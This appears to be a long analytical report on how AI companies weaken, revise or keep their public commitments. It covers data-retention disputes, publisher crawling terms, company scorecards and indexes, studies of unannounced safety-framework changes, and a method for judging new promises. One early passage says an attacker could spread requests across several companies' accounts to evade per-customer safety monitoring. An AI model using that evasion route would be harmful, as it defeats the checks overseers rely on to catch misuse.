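Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if the system had flagged it for potentially serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read it, using software that prevented copying and recorded each viewing. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, the company could keep text for up to two years if it flagged a violation.

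These protections weren't enough for Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft restricted Fable internally because of the rule and left it out of its employees' version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Microsoft could still use other Claude models without retention, so it could refuse Fable without leaving Anthropic.

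On 20 August, 72 days after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required data in their own cloud systems. On 2 September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which automated monitoring would run on customers' clouds. On 23 November, 167 days after the original rule began, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

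The change may be smaller than it sounds for some customers, because Anthropic had already said in June that data from businesses using Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud would stay in those environments. The plan also did not restore zero retention. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, pointed out in August that companies would still have to keep 30 days of text, even if Anthropic no longer held it. A law firm, for example, would no longer have to give Anthropic confidential documents to store, but it would still have a copy that somebody could steal or demand in court.

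Anthropic's original reason still holds fairly well after this change. It depends on software examining many requests together, which is possible wherever the customer stores them. But if an attacker spreads requests across several companies' accounts, a monitor with access to only one company's data might miss the pattern.

### Why one change took months and the others a day

Lost business doesn't explain the speed of these reversals well. Microsoft's restriction on Fable is the clearest sign of a lost customer in any of the three disputes, yet Anthropic took longest to change the retention rule. Anthropic changed the research limits, which affected very few requests, in a day. Meta edited its terms almost as fast, although most publishers would have struggled to leave.

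The timing fits better with how much work it took to replace each rule. Meta could edit a sentence in its terms before anyone had to accept them. Anthropic already had a visible way to pass requests to another model and could extend it to AI research. Anthropic needed a system that could run on other companies' clouds before it could move customers' data without giving up its monitoring.

Clear wording probably helped too, because publishers could point to the word "train", and researchers to "not visible to the user", so each company knew what it could change to calm the dispute. OpenAI's critics made a similarly precise request, and within days they got limits on purchased data added to its Pentagon contract. Anthropic would give up much more by restoring its old promise to pause training, because it might then have to stop its main work while competitors continued.

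### Where the withdrawn wording may survive

Meta said several of its older documents, including its terms for generative AI in adverts, already contained language about crawling. When it paused the new commercial terms, it also paused updates to three related documents, covering product catalogues, self-service adverts and AI-generated adverts. It said its existing terms would remain in effect. Some businesses may therefore already have agreed to a form of crawling, although the older permissions could be much narrower than the withdrawn one.

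Anyone looking for the clause would need to compare all of these documents, not just the commercial terms, and could search for the phrase "test credentials". The October text allowed Meta to create these credentials when it crawled a site. Grimmelmann thought this would technically let the company sign up as a fake user to get past a publisher's registration page. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would also use such accounts to get past paywalls.

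The terms could also return after the consultation, since Meta has promised a further update. Norwegian publishers have said that under a new version, they would want Meta to respect publishers' refusals to let it crawl their sites, and to use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. They would also want Meta to promise not to make publishers less visible on its platforms for refusing the terms.

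## Studies that count commitments and revisions across companies

The disputes described so far came to light because a reporter, a watchdog or an insider noticed something. Few people would have written about a company that kept an awkward promise or tightened a rule nobody was arguing about, so these cases can't show how often AI companies break or weaken their commitments. Studies that apply the same criteria to a whole group of companies are less prone to this bias because they also count commitments that were kept or strengthened.

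### Scores for promises to governments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the evidence available by the end of 2024. The average score was about 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

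The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. They used only what the companies had published, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators and Anthropic 24. That gap means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

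A 0 means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Fernhill, the fictional developer, could have an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal its model weights. If it had never written about the programme, it would score 0 for that indicator, the same as a company with no programme.

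This problem is probably worst for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, because details could help a thief. But each of the three indicators in this area was satisfied by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could disclose more. Their paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. The higher one can't be right, because with 11 companies on zero and none on full marks, the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent.

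High scores also call for caution. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio because they don't make any. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. They credited helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. OpenAI's score is therefore good evidence that it published a lot about its practices, but weaker evidence that it kept its promises.

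Silence is more significant for the Seoul commitments, because the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks. In its February 2025 report, the Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group announced these results nine days after the deadline, so they don't distinguish late companies, such as xAI, from companies that never published anything. The report also criticised frameworks for vague risk thresholds, a judgement about quality that is more open to dispute than whether a document exists.

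### Two counts of revisions

The White House and Seoul scores each cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether companies changed their promises. Two other studies used archived pages to count changes over several years. Piao and colleagues studied companies' rules for people who report security flaws, and *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers privacy policies. Neither study included safety frameworks.

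| | Rules on reporting flaws (Piao and colleagues) | Privacy policies (Tao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The 48 of 264 AI vendors whose rules mentioned AI flaws | 11 providers of language models in five countries |
| Period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2021 to August 2025 |
| What they counted | 205 changes to the parts about AI | 3,463 sentences added, deleted or modified across 74 versions |
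| How they sorted the changes | By part of the policy, such as scope or rewards | By topic, such as data collection or model training |
| Comparison with outside events | Totals for 320 reported AI incidents | A timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions |

Of the 205 changes to the rules on flaws, 38 per cent concerned what companies would accept and 19 per cent what they would exclude. Most of the rest dealt with matters such as rewards and testing rules. The earliest change was an exclusion by the travel site Tripadvisor in December 2018. In 2024, the researchers found fifteen cases of companies including AI flaws for the first time, which suggests that coverage was mostly growing.

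However, the way the study chose its 48 companies would have hidden some withdrawals. It looked for companies whose current rules mentioned AI, then traced the history of those rules. A company that accepted reports of AI flaws in 2023 but had removed every mention of them by 2025 would not have been in the sample.

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for excluding some AI flaws, and theirs is one of the few studies to count stated rationales. Eight companies said the flaws had no demonstrable impact on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws could not be reliably reproduced. Four said the risk was low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not simply patch the flaws. The researchers did not track whether these reasons changed.

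The privacy study has many more edits, but a few companies dominate it. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 74 versions, while ByteDance has only one, so it contributes no edits. The study leaves out Google's and Meta's main privacy policies because they cover much more than AI.

Some of the edits were clearly weaker or stronger than the text they replaced. Mistral had said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, and later changed this to "good practices". OpenAI tightened a sentence about storing personal information by adding the word "only". But Tao and colleagues did not sort the edits by direction, so their totals can't show whether privacy promises got weaker overall. They found that the share of sentences containing a vague word such as "might" fell from 81 per cent in 2023 to 75 per cent in 2025, though that measure would probably miss a change like Mistral's.

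### Whether revisions followed outside events

Neither study measured what share of revisions followed an outside event. Piao and colleagues compared only overall totals and did not check whether individual companies revised their rules after their own incidents. About 70 per cent of the AI-related policy changes came in 2023 and 2024, compared with 45 per cent of the incidents, and the first public incidents came years before the first policy change. They concluded that companies may have addressed AI flaws after the incidents occurred.

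Tao and colleagues compared policy versions with the dates of related events. Mistral stopped saying that it "does not collect private or customer data" in December 2023, when it launched a product. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' data to train Grok. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no visible effect on US companies' policies.

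The researchers call launches and regulatory actions "the primary drivers" of edits in their abstract, but say in the body of the paper that they treat the matches as correlations. The cautious version is better supported. xAI's nine versions span twenty months, or about one every two and a half months, so a revision would often have appeared within three months of a randomly chosen date. The xAI example is persuasive mainly because the new section addressed the subject of the lawsuit, including the company's legal basis for using Europeans' data.

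The timeline also wasn't designed to measure scrutiny in general. It has no separate category for press criticism or staff protest, and the researchers didn't try to list every relevant event. If a newspaper story prompted one of the 3,463 edits, their method would probably have missed the connection.

### Indexes with more than one edition

Two indexes have graded AI companies several times, which allows some comparison over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

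The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Safety Index, winter 2025 to summer 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
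|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ to C+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ to C | −14 |
| Google | 76.7% | C to C | −6 |
| Meta | 66.7% | D to D+ | −29 |
| xAI | Did not sign | D to F | First scored in 2025, at 14 |

Meta's results vary with what an index measures. Its transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but its safety grade has been rising. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that Meta failed the first Safety Index in 2024. The reviewers credited the more detailed safety framework Meta has published since then.

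Part of the fall in transparency scores came from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators in 2025 and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place. In 2024, every company prepared a report for the index, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points.

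The companies' ranking may be a better guide than their average score, because a harder test should lower every score but need not change the order. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. New indicators can still favour some companies over others, so a retreat is clearest when a company withholds something it used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Even that breaks a promise only if the company had said it would keep publishing the figures.

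Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, which borrowed the index's method, so the two sets of scores are not fully independent. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's transparency scores.

The Safety Index's method has changed less. Of its 37 indicators, 35 come from the winter 2025 edition, and only one reviewer is new. But the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both count towards the grade for current harms, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct. Letter grades can also make small differences in score look large. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 points that the index assigns to a C+. The index's table and Axios give OpenAI a C, but a passage in the same report gives it a C+.

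The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin of Encode accused OpenAI and Anthropic of weakening or avoiding their commitments. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much any one reviewer affected a score.

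The Safety Index also contains the closest thing to a count of weakened promises. Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks. The institute reports that four of these five, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed a pause in principle, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if competitors in several countries stop at the same time.

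It would be a mistake to apply the four-out-of-five proportion to AI companies' promises in general. A pledge to stop work is probably the most burdensome promise in a safety framework, so companies have more reason to abandon it than, say, a promise to publish a report. The institute also doesn't give a rule for deciding when a pledge has become weaker. Whether OpenAI weakened its pledge is more debatable than whether Anthropic did, because OpenAI's framework still requires a halt at the Critical threshold.

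### How corporate climate targets for 2020 ended

Companies' targets for cutting carbon emissions offer a base rate from outside AI. These targets usually have a number and an end date, so researchers can look up what happened to each one. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) does this for 1,041 firms with targets that ended in 2020.

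| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 88 | 9% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |
| Remaining firms, which presumably met their targets | 633 | 61% |

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the firms whose targets disappeared. When 2020 arrived, it did not mention its old target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Someone who read only the latest statement would have seen ambitious targets without learning that an earlier one was unresolved.

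The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found that, on average, a missed target was not followed by a significant stock market reaction or a significant change in the tone of the firm's press coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But firms' press coverage and environmental ratings had improved significantly when they first announced these targets.

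With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. It also can't fully distinguish investors who didn't care about the failures from those who didn't know about them. The second explanation is plausible because a firm that didn't disclose its results was unlikely to get bad press. Journalists mostly relied on firms' own disclosures, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* notes.

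The 31 per cent of climate targets that disappeared cannot be assumed to match the share for AI companies' promises. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and several groups follow their policies closely, so a deleted sentence is more likely to be noticed than one airline's emissions target among a thousand. On the other hand, few AI commitments have a number and a deadline, which makes it harder to tell when one has lapsed. The climate study's most useful lesson for AI is that counting only known failures can miss most of the commitments that companies have not shown they met. In that study, more than three times as many targets disappeared as failed.

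### What nobody has measured

No study has yet measured how often AI companies weaken their commitments when they are not under scrutiny. None of these studies reports how often companies give a reason for a revision, or how often they later replace that reason with another.

Researchers could start with the privacy edits and label each one as stronger, weaker or neutral, ideally without knowing which company wrote it or when. They could then compare the edits companies made soon after lawsuits, press stories or protests with those made at quieter times.

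To test whether a company tends to weaken its policies when nobody is criticising it, researchers would need to know how common quiet periods were. Suppose a company weakened its policies ten times in two years, and eight of those edits came in months without criticism. If four-fifths of the months were quiet, we would expect eight by chance, so the count would not be evidence that the company was avoiding attention. Researchers would also have to separate criticism that came before an edit from criticism that the edit caused. Otherwise, a company that weakened a rule in a quiet week and was caught the next day would appear to have acted under scrutiny.

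The count would still miss some changes, such as OpenAI's reinterpretation of its safety framework in February 2026, which did not change the text. Gaps between archived copies would also make many older edits hard to date.

There may not yet be enough revisions to safety frameworks for useful statistics. Only four of the twelve companies on METR's list had updated theirs by December 2025, so an update by one more would have raised the share from 33 to 42 per cent. The share also does not show whether the new text was stronger or weaker.

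## What a changed reason reveals, and how to judge the next promise

Few safety frameworks have been revised, so much of the evidence on changed reasons still comes from individual disputes. The table below gives the number of days from the first public criticism to the company's first concession or fuller explanation, unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Case | Change | Notice | Days to respond | Reason offered | Direction | Evidence from inside |
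|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | Deletion | Rewrite announced, deletion not mentioned | 4 | Clarity, then national security work | Weaker | None |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Deletion | New principles announced, deletion not mentioned | Reasons came with the change | General-purpose technology, shared frameworks, global competition | Weaker | A former researcher's account of later events |
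| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Added terms | Announced | 3, from the deal | The first deal was rushed | Stronger | Altman's memo, contract papers |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2024–25 | Plan, then reversal | Announced | At most 129 | Need for capital, then talks with attorneys general | Weaker, then partly restored | Former staff's objections |
| OpenAI's mission on its tax form | Replacement | None | No explanation found | None | Disputed | None |
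| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Terms withdrawn | Emails to former staff | 1 | Altman did not know | Better for staff | Signed papers |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Deletion | Announced | Reasons came with the change | Unclear tests, politics, rivals | Weaker | Statements by staff |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Reinterpretation | Note in the system card | Reason came with the release | Ambiguous wording | Weaker | None |
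| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Exemption | None | 8, from the release | "Experimental" release | Weaker | None |
| Deep Think, 2026 | Exemption | None | Unknown | Earlier tests still applied | Weaker | None |
| xAI's limit on lying, 2026 | Deletion | New framework published, deletion not mentioned | No explanation found | None | Weaker | None |
| Meta's crawling terms, 2026 | Edit, then pause | Public statements | 1 for the edit, 21 for the pause | Clarification, then consultation | Better for publishers | None |
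| Anthropic's hidden limits, 2026 | Limits made visible | Announced | 1 | "Wrong tradeoff" | Better for users | None |
| Anthropic's data retention, 2026 | Storage moved to customers | Announced | 72 for the plan, 167 for the change | Original safety reason kept | Better for business customers | None |

Criticism worked best against rules that companies had imposed on other people. Departing staff at OpenAI, publishers with Meta accounts and Anthropic's customers all won concessions, sometimes within a day. But when a company dropped a limit on its own conduct, critics rarely got it back. Google's weapons pledge, OpenAI's military ban, Anthropic's promise to pause and xAI's limit on lying have not been restored. A publisher can sue Meta and a customer can buy from someone else, but hardly anyone can enforce a promise made to the public.

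OpenAI's nonprofit control and its Pentagon contract are the exceptions, and in both cases outsiders had leverage. Attorneys general could go to court over the nonprofit's control, and users were leaving for a rival over the contract.

Companies also tended to announce a new document without mentioning the promise they had removed. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that plenty of reporters noticed anyway when Google dropped its weapons pledge. When Bloomberg asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson shared a blog post in reply, according to Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Anthropic was more open and explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments.

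### How often companies mention what they weaken

A larger sample suggests that this habit is widespread. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive safety frameworks from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change if it altered what the commitment required, such as who had to act, how firmly, or at what threshold. For each change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

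A reader relying on the companies' own accounts of their revisions would not learn of 64 per cent of 392 changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a mention of the general type of commitment counts as disclosure. xAI is excluded because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the commitments they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, compared with 52 per cent of those they strengthened. For example, Google DeepMind set a threshold at the point where AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

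Zhu also reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, but this figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakening changes would drop to about 48 per cent. Some additions are probably trivial, so the fair figure may lie between the two.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped, which means they helped assess Anthropic's own policies. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

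### Rival explanations

Suppose Fernhill, the fictional developer, weakens its testing rule and says the field has moved on. Fernhill may have learned something or be worried about a rival. Its lawyers or a customer may have asked for the change. The old wording may have been unclear, or the reason Fernhill first gave may never have been the real one. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each should leave different evidence.

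If Fernhill learned something, it should be able to point to a result that came before the edit, and the new rule should fix the problem the result exposed. Anthropic's inconclusive trial on biological risk is some evidence of this kind. The trial is a good reason to change the tests, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause, since a company can also pause when it is unsure. A company that is learning should sometimes tighten its rules too, as OpenAI did when it made its Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach.

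Competition is easiest to identify when the rule itself refers to rivals, as Anthropic's remaining promises to delay do. It also helps to know when someone first made the argument. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) suggested an "escape clause" for companies whose careless rivals were close to overtaking them. It appeared about 17 months before Anthropic's rewrite, so he did not invent the argument to defend the rewrite. But Anthropic had put a similar condition only in a footnote, not in its main promise.

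Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, so outsiders have to infer its influence from timing and borrowed wording. Anthropic and xAI both produced frameworks for SB 53, California's safety law, shortly before it took effect. Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats the law's language on updates almost word for word. The framework also lists four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check its description of the changes. Legal edits might also explain why OpenAI changed the wording of its mission on its tax form.

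If customer pressure caused a change, there should be a customer request that the change satisfies. Turner describes a Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 that gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He also quotes a news report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018. This is good evidence about Google's 2026 contract, but it can't show why Google deleted its weapons pledge a year earlier. Among the commercial disputes, the evidence of customer pressure is clearest for Anthropic's retention rule, because Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model before Anthropic changed the rule.

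If poor drafting is to blame, somebody may have noticed the problem before it mattered, and the company should fix it soon afterwards. OpenAI blamed poor drafting in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. AI Lab Watch had noted the problem in a 2025 footnote, but the sentence is still in force. Meta removed the ambiguity in its crawling terms in a day.

Outsiders usually need private papers from the time to show that a stated reason was never the real one. The best they have are about OpenAI, namely Brockman's journal and the signed exit agreements. Even these mostly show that OpenAI left something out, not that its stated need for capital was false. The other companies may look more candid partly because nobody has leaked or obtained their equivalent papers.

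### Why the text rarely settles the motive

A weaker policy doesn't always mean weaker practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that a company might improve its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. They add that without a changelog or a stated reason, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them.

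People in the same company can also want different things, as they did at Google. The senior managers who assured Turner that Google would refuse the Pentagon's terms might have been misleading him, but they might also have believed what they said. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees had signed Turner's petition asking Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to fight for them. Over 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Turner also thinks an ethics review led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract. Judging Google's intentions by the drone contract alone would lead to a very different view than judging them by the Pentagon deal alone.

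Zhu considers two explanations for incomplete changelogs that don't require anyone to lie. The first is *structural secrecy*, the term sociologist Diane Vaughan used in explaining the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how specialisation stops any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. If this were the whole explanation, companies should omit strengthened and weakened promises about equally often. They omit weakened ones more often, which fits better with the second explanation, decoupling. But Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be most eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

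### How far one edit should move an observer

An observer who doesn't know the motive for an edit can still ask how much it should change their trust in a promise. The numbers in this example are invented.

An observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Fernhill's testing promise is binding, meaning that Fernhill would keep it even if it had to give up a lot to do so. The odds are therefore 60 to 40, or 1.5. A week before a launch, the observer discovers that Fernhill has weakened the promise without telling anyone, and judges this to be four times as likely if the promise is not binding as if it is. Dividing 1.5 by 4 gives new odds of 0.375. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the observer now thinks there is about a 27 per cent chance (0.375 / 1.375) that the promise is binding.

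Other behaviour would raise the observer's estimate that the promise is binding. Suppose Fernhill had instead published the proposed change two months ahead and asked for comments. If the observer thinks this is twice as likely when a promise is binding, the odds double to 3, or 75 per cent. Or suppose Fernhill held back a finished model for six weeks because its tests were incomplete. If the observer thinks this is six times as likely when the promise is binding, the original odds rise to 9, or 90 per cent. The same delay after the unannounced edit would raise the odds from 0.375 to 2.25, or about 69 per cent.

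The result depends heavily on the ratio of four, and nobody has measured the real one. Unannounced changes are so common in Zhu's sample that silence alone may be weak evidence. Companies were only about 1.3 times as likely to leave a weakening unannounced as a strengthening. That isn't the ratio the observer needs, but one that small would lower the 60 per cent only to about 53. To justify a ratio of four, the observer would need further evidence, such as the timing of the edit or a refusal to explain it.

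Anthropic's version 2.2 is one of the closest real cases, because it narrowed a security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it. But Anthropic published a redline, so the observer should divide the odds by less than four. The observer should also count each decision only once. If Fernhill edited three pages on one afternoon, dividing the odds by four for each page would exaggerate the evidence.

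### A short test for a new promise

The cases suggest six questions to ask about a new promise. The table applies them to one promise from Meta and one from OpenAI. On 28 October 2026, Meta's Andy Stone wrote that the company did "not plan to make policy changes without a full consultation", as Tameez reported. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to notify California's attorney general before changing its company's mission.

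| Question | Meta's promise to consult | OpenAI's promise to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | Vague, since Meta did not define "full consultation" | Specific: 21 days' written notice |
| What has it already cost? | A delay to the new terms | Little so far |
| Who can waive it? | Meta | OpenAI, but only with the state's consent |
| Who will hear about changes to it? | Meta has promised only a general "further update" | The attorney general, though perhaps not the public |
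| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, publishers will know whether Meta consulted them | Yes, since the attorney general receives the notice |
| What is the penalty for breaking it? | None in the promise itself | A court can enforce it |

Specificity matters most, because without it nobody can show that the company broke the promise. After scoring companies on their White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion. They also suggested that companies report their progress, for example after six months. Meta's promise would be much stronger if the company listed the groups it would consult and said when it would publish their comments.

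The questions about cost and waivers concern different ways of making a promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) distinguishes costly signals, which show what a government wants or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible for the government to break its word. The paper is about how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use a decisive AI advantage against them, but the distinction also applies to companies. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a costly signal. It is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in February 2026, but it doesn't stop them from accepting similar terms later.

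A company can also make a promise harder to waive without giving anyone a veto. Turner drafted a plan for a seven-member body to review Google's contracts, with two seats for the cloud division that sells them. The body could only give advice, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose when the company's leaders had overruled it. Google would also have to give notice before dissolving the body. Google does not appear to have adopted the plan.

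The most useful way to notify readers of changes is to list every one. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but not to list each one. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A redline would meet most of this need. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 of its policy marked all five material changes, while its written summaries missed two.

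A penalty has to be large enough to matter. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time, which was 730,000 times larger. The fine would hardly trouble OpenAI, though an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules might. The injunctions against Meta had more effect because they blocked the new terms.

### The case against keeping score

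The main objection to tracking broken promises is that it punishes the companies that promise most. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, raised it when someone proposed a "wall of shame" for companies that backpedal on safety. He argued that such a site would discourage companies from making commitments that outsiders could prove they had broken. He also thought a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some is usually better than one that makes none.

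In Zhu's sample, Anthropic accounts for 165 of about 480 material changes, roughly a third, partly because its policies contained the most commitments. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework account for none. Ranking companies by their number of weakened promises would therefore put Anthropic near the bottom and these companies at the top.

One possible remedy is to also track the promises companies never made. Suppose a tracker lists ten useful safety measures. Fernhill promises all ten and carries out seven, while a competitor promises none and publishes no evidence of doing any. Counting only broken promises would make Fernhill look worse, with three to the competitor's zero. A table with separate colours for "kept", "promised but not kept" and "never promised" would rightly make Fernhill look better.

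Stein-Perlman called a similar proposal progress, but thought nearly all existing commitments were too vague and too different from one another for it to work well. He preferred to pay more attention to what companies do. That avoids rewarding silence, but outsiders can't observe much of what happens inside a company, and specific promises give them something to ask about. Trackers could also treat a change more leniently if the company announced it in advance and gave a reason others could check, since otherwise companies gain little by being open about changes.

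Companies may also write vaguely because people are watching. Stein-Perlman was less concerned about clear violations than about policies so weak or opaque that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe. Some edits fit this concern. Google DeepMind removed the "2x" from its threshold, and xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying six months after California gained the power to enforce it.

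Neither edit shows that scrutiny caused the change, since a company may not know what number to choose. Vague wording became slightly less common in AI companies' privacy policies between 2023 and 2025, even though the public was watching those companies more closely. To test whether scrutiny makes wording vaguer, researchers could compare how often precise wording disappears from closely followed policies and from ones that few people read.

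Trackers can reduce the temptation by counting the removal of a number as a weakening, as Zhu did with the missing "2x". A company could still avoid the penalty by never publishing a number. Only a minimum standard for every developer would prevent that, and SB 53 doesn't set one.
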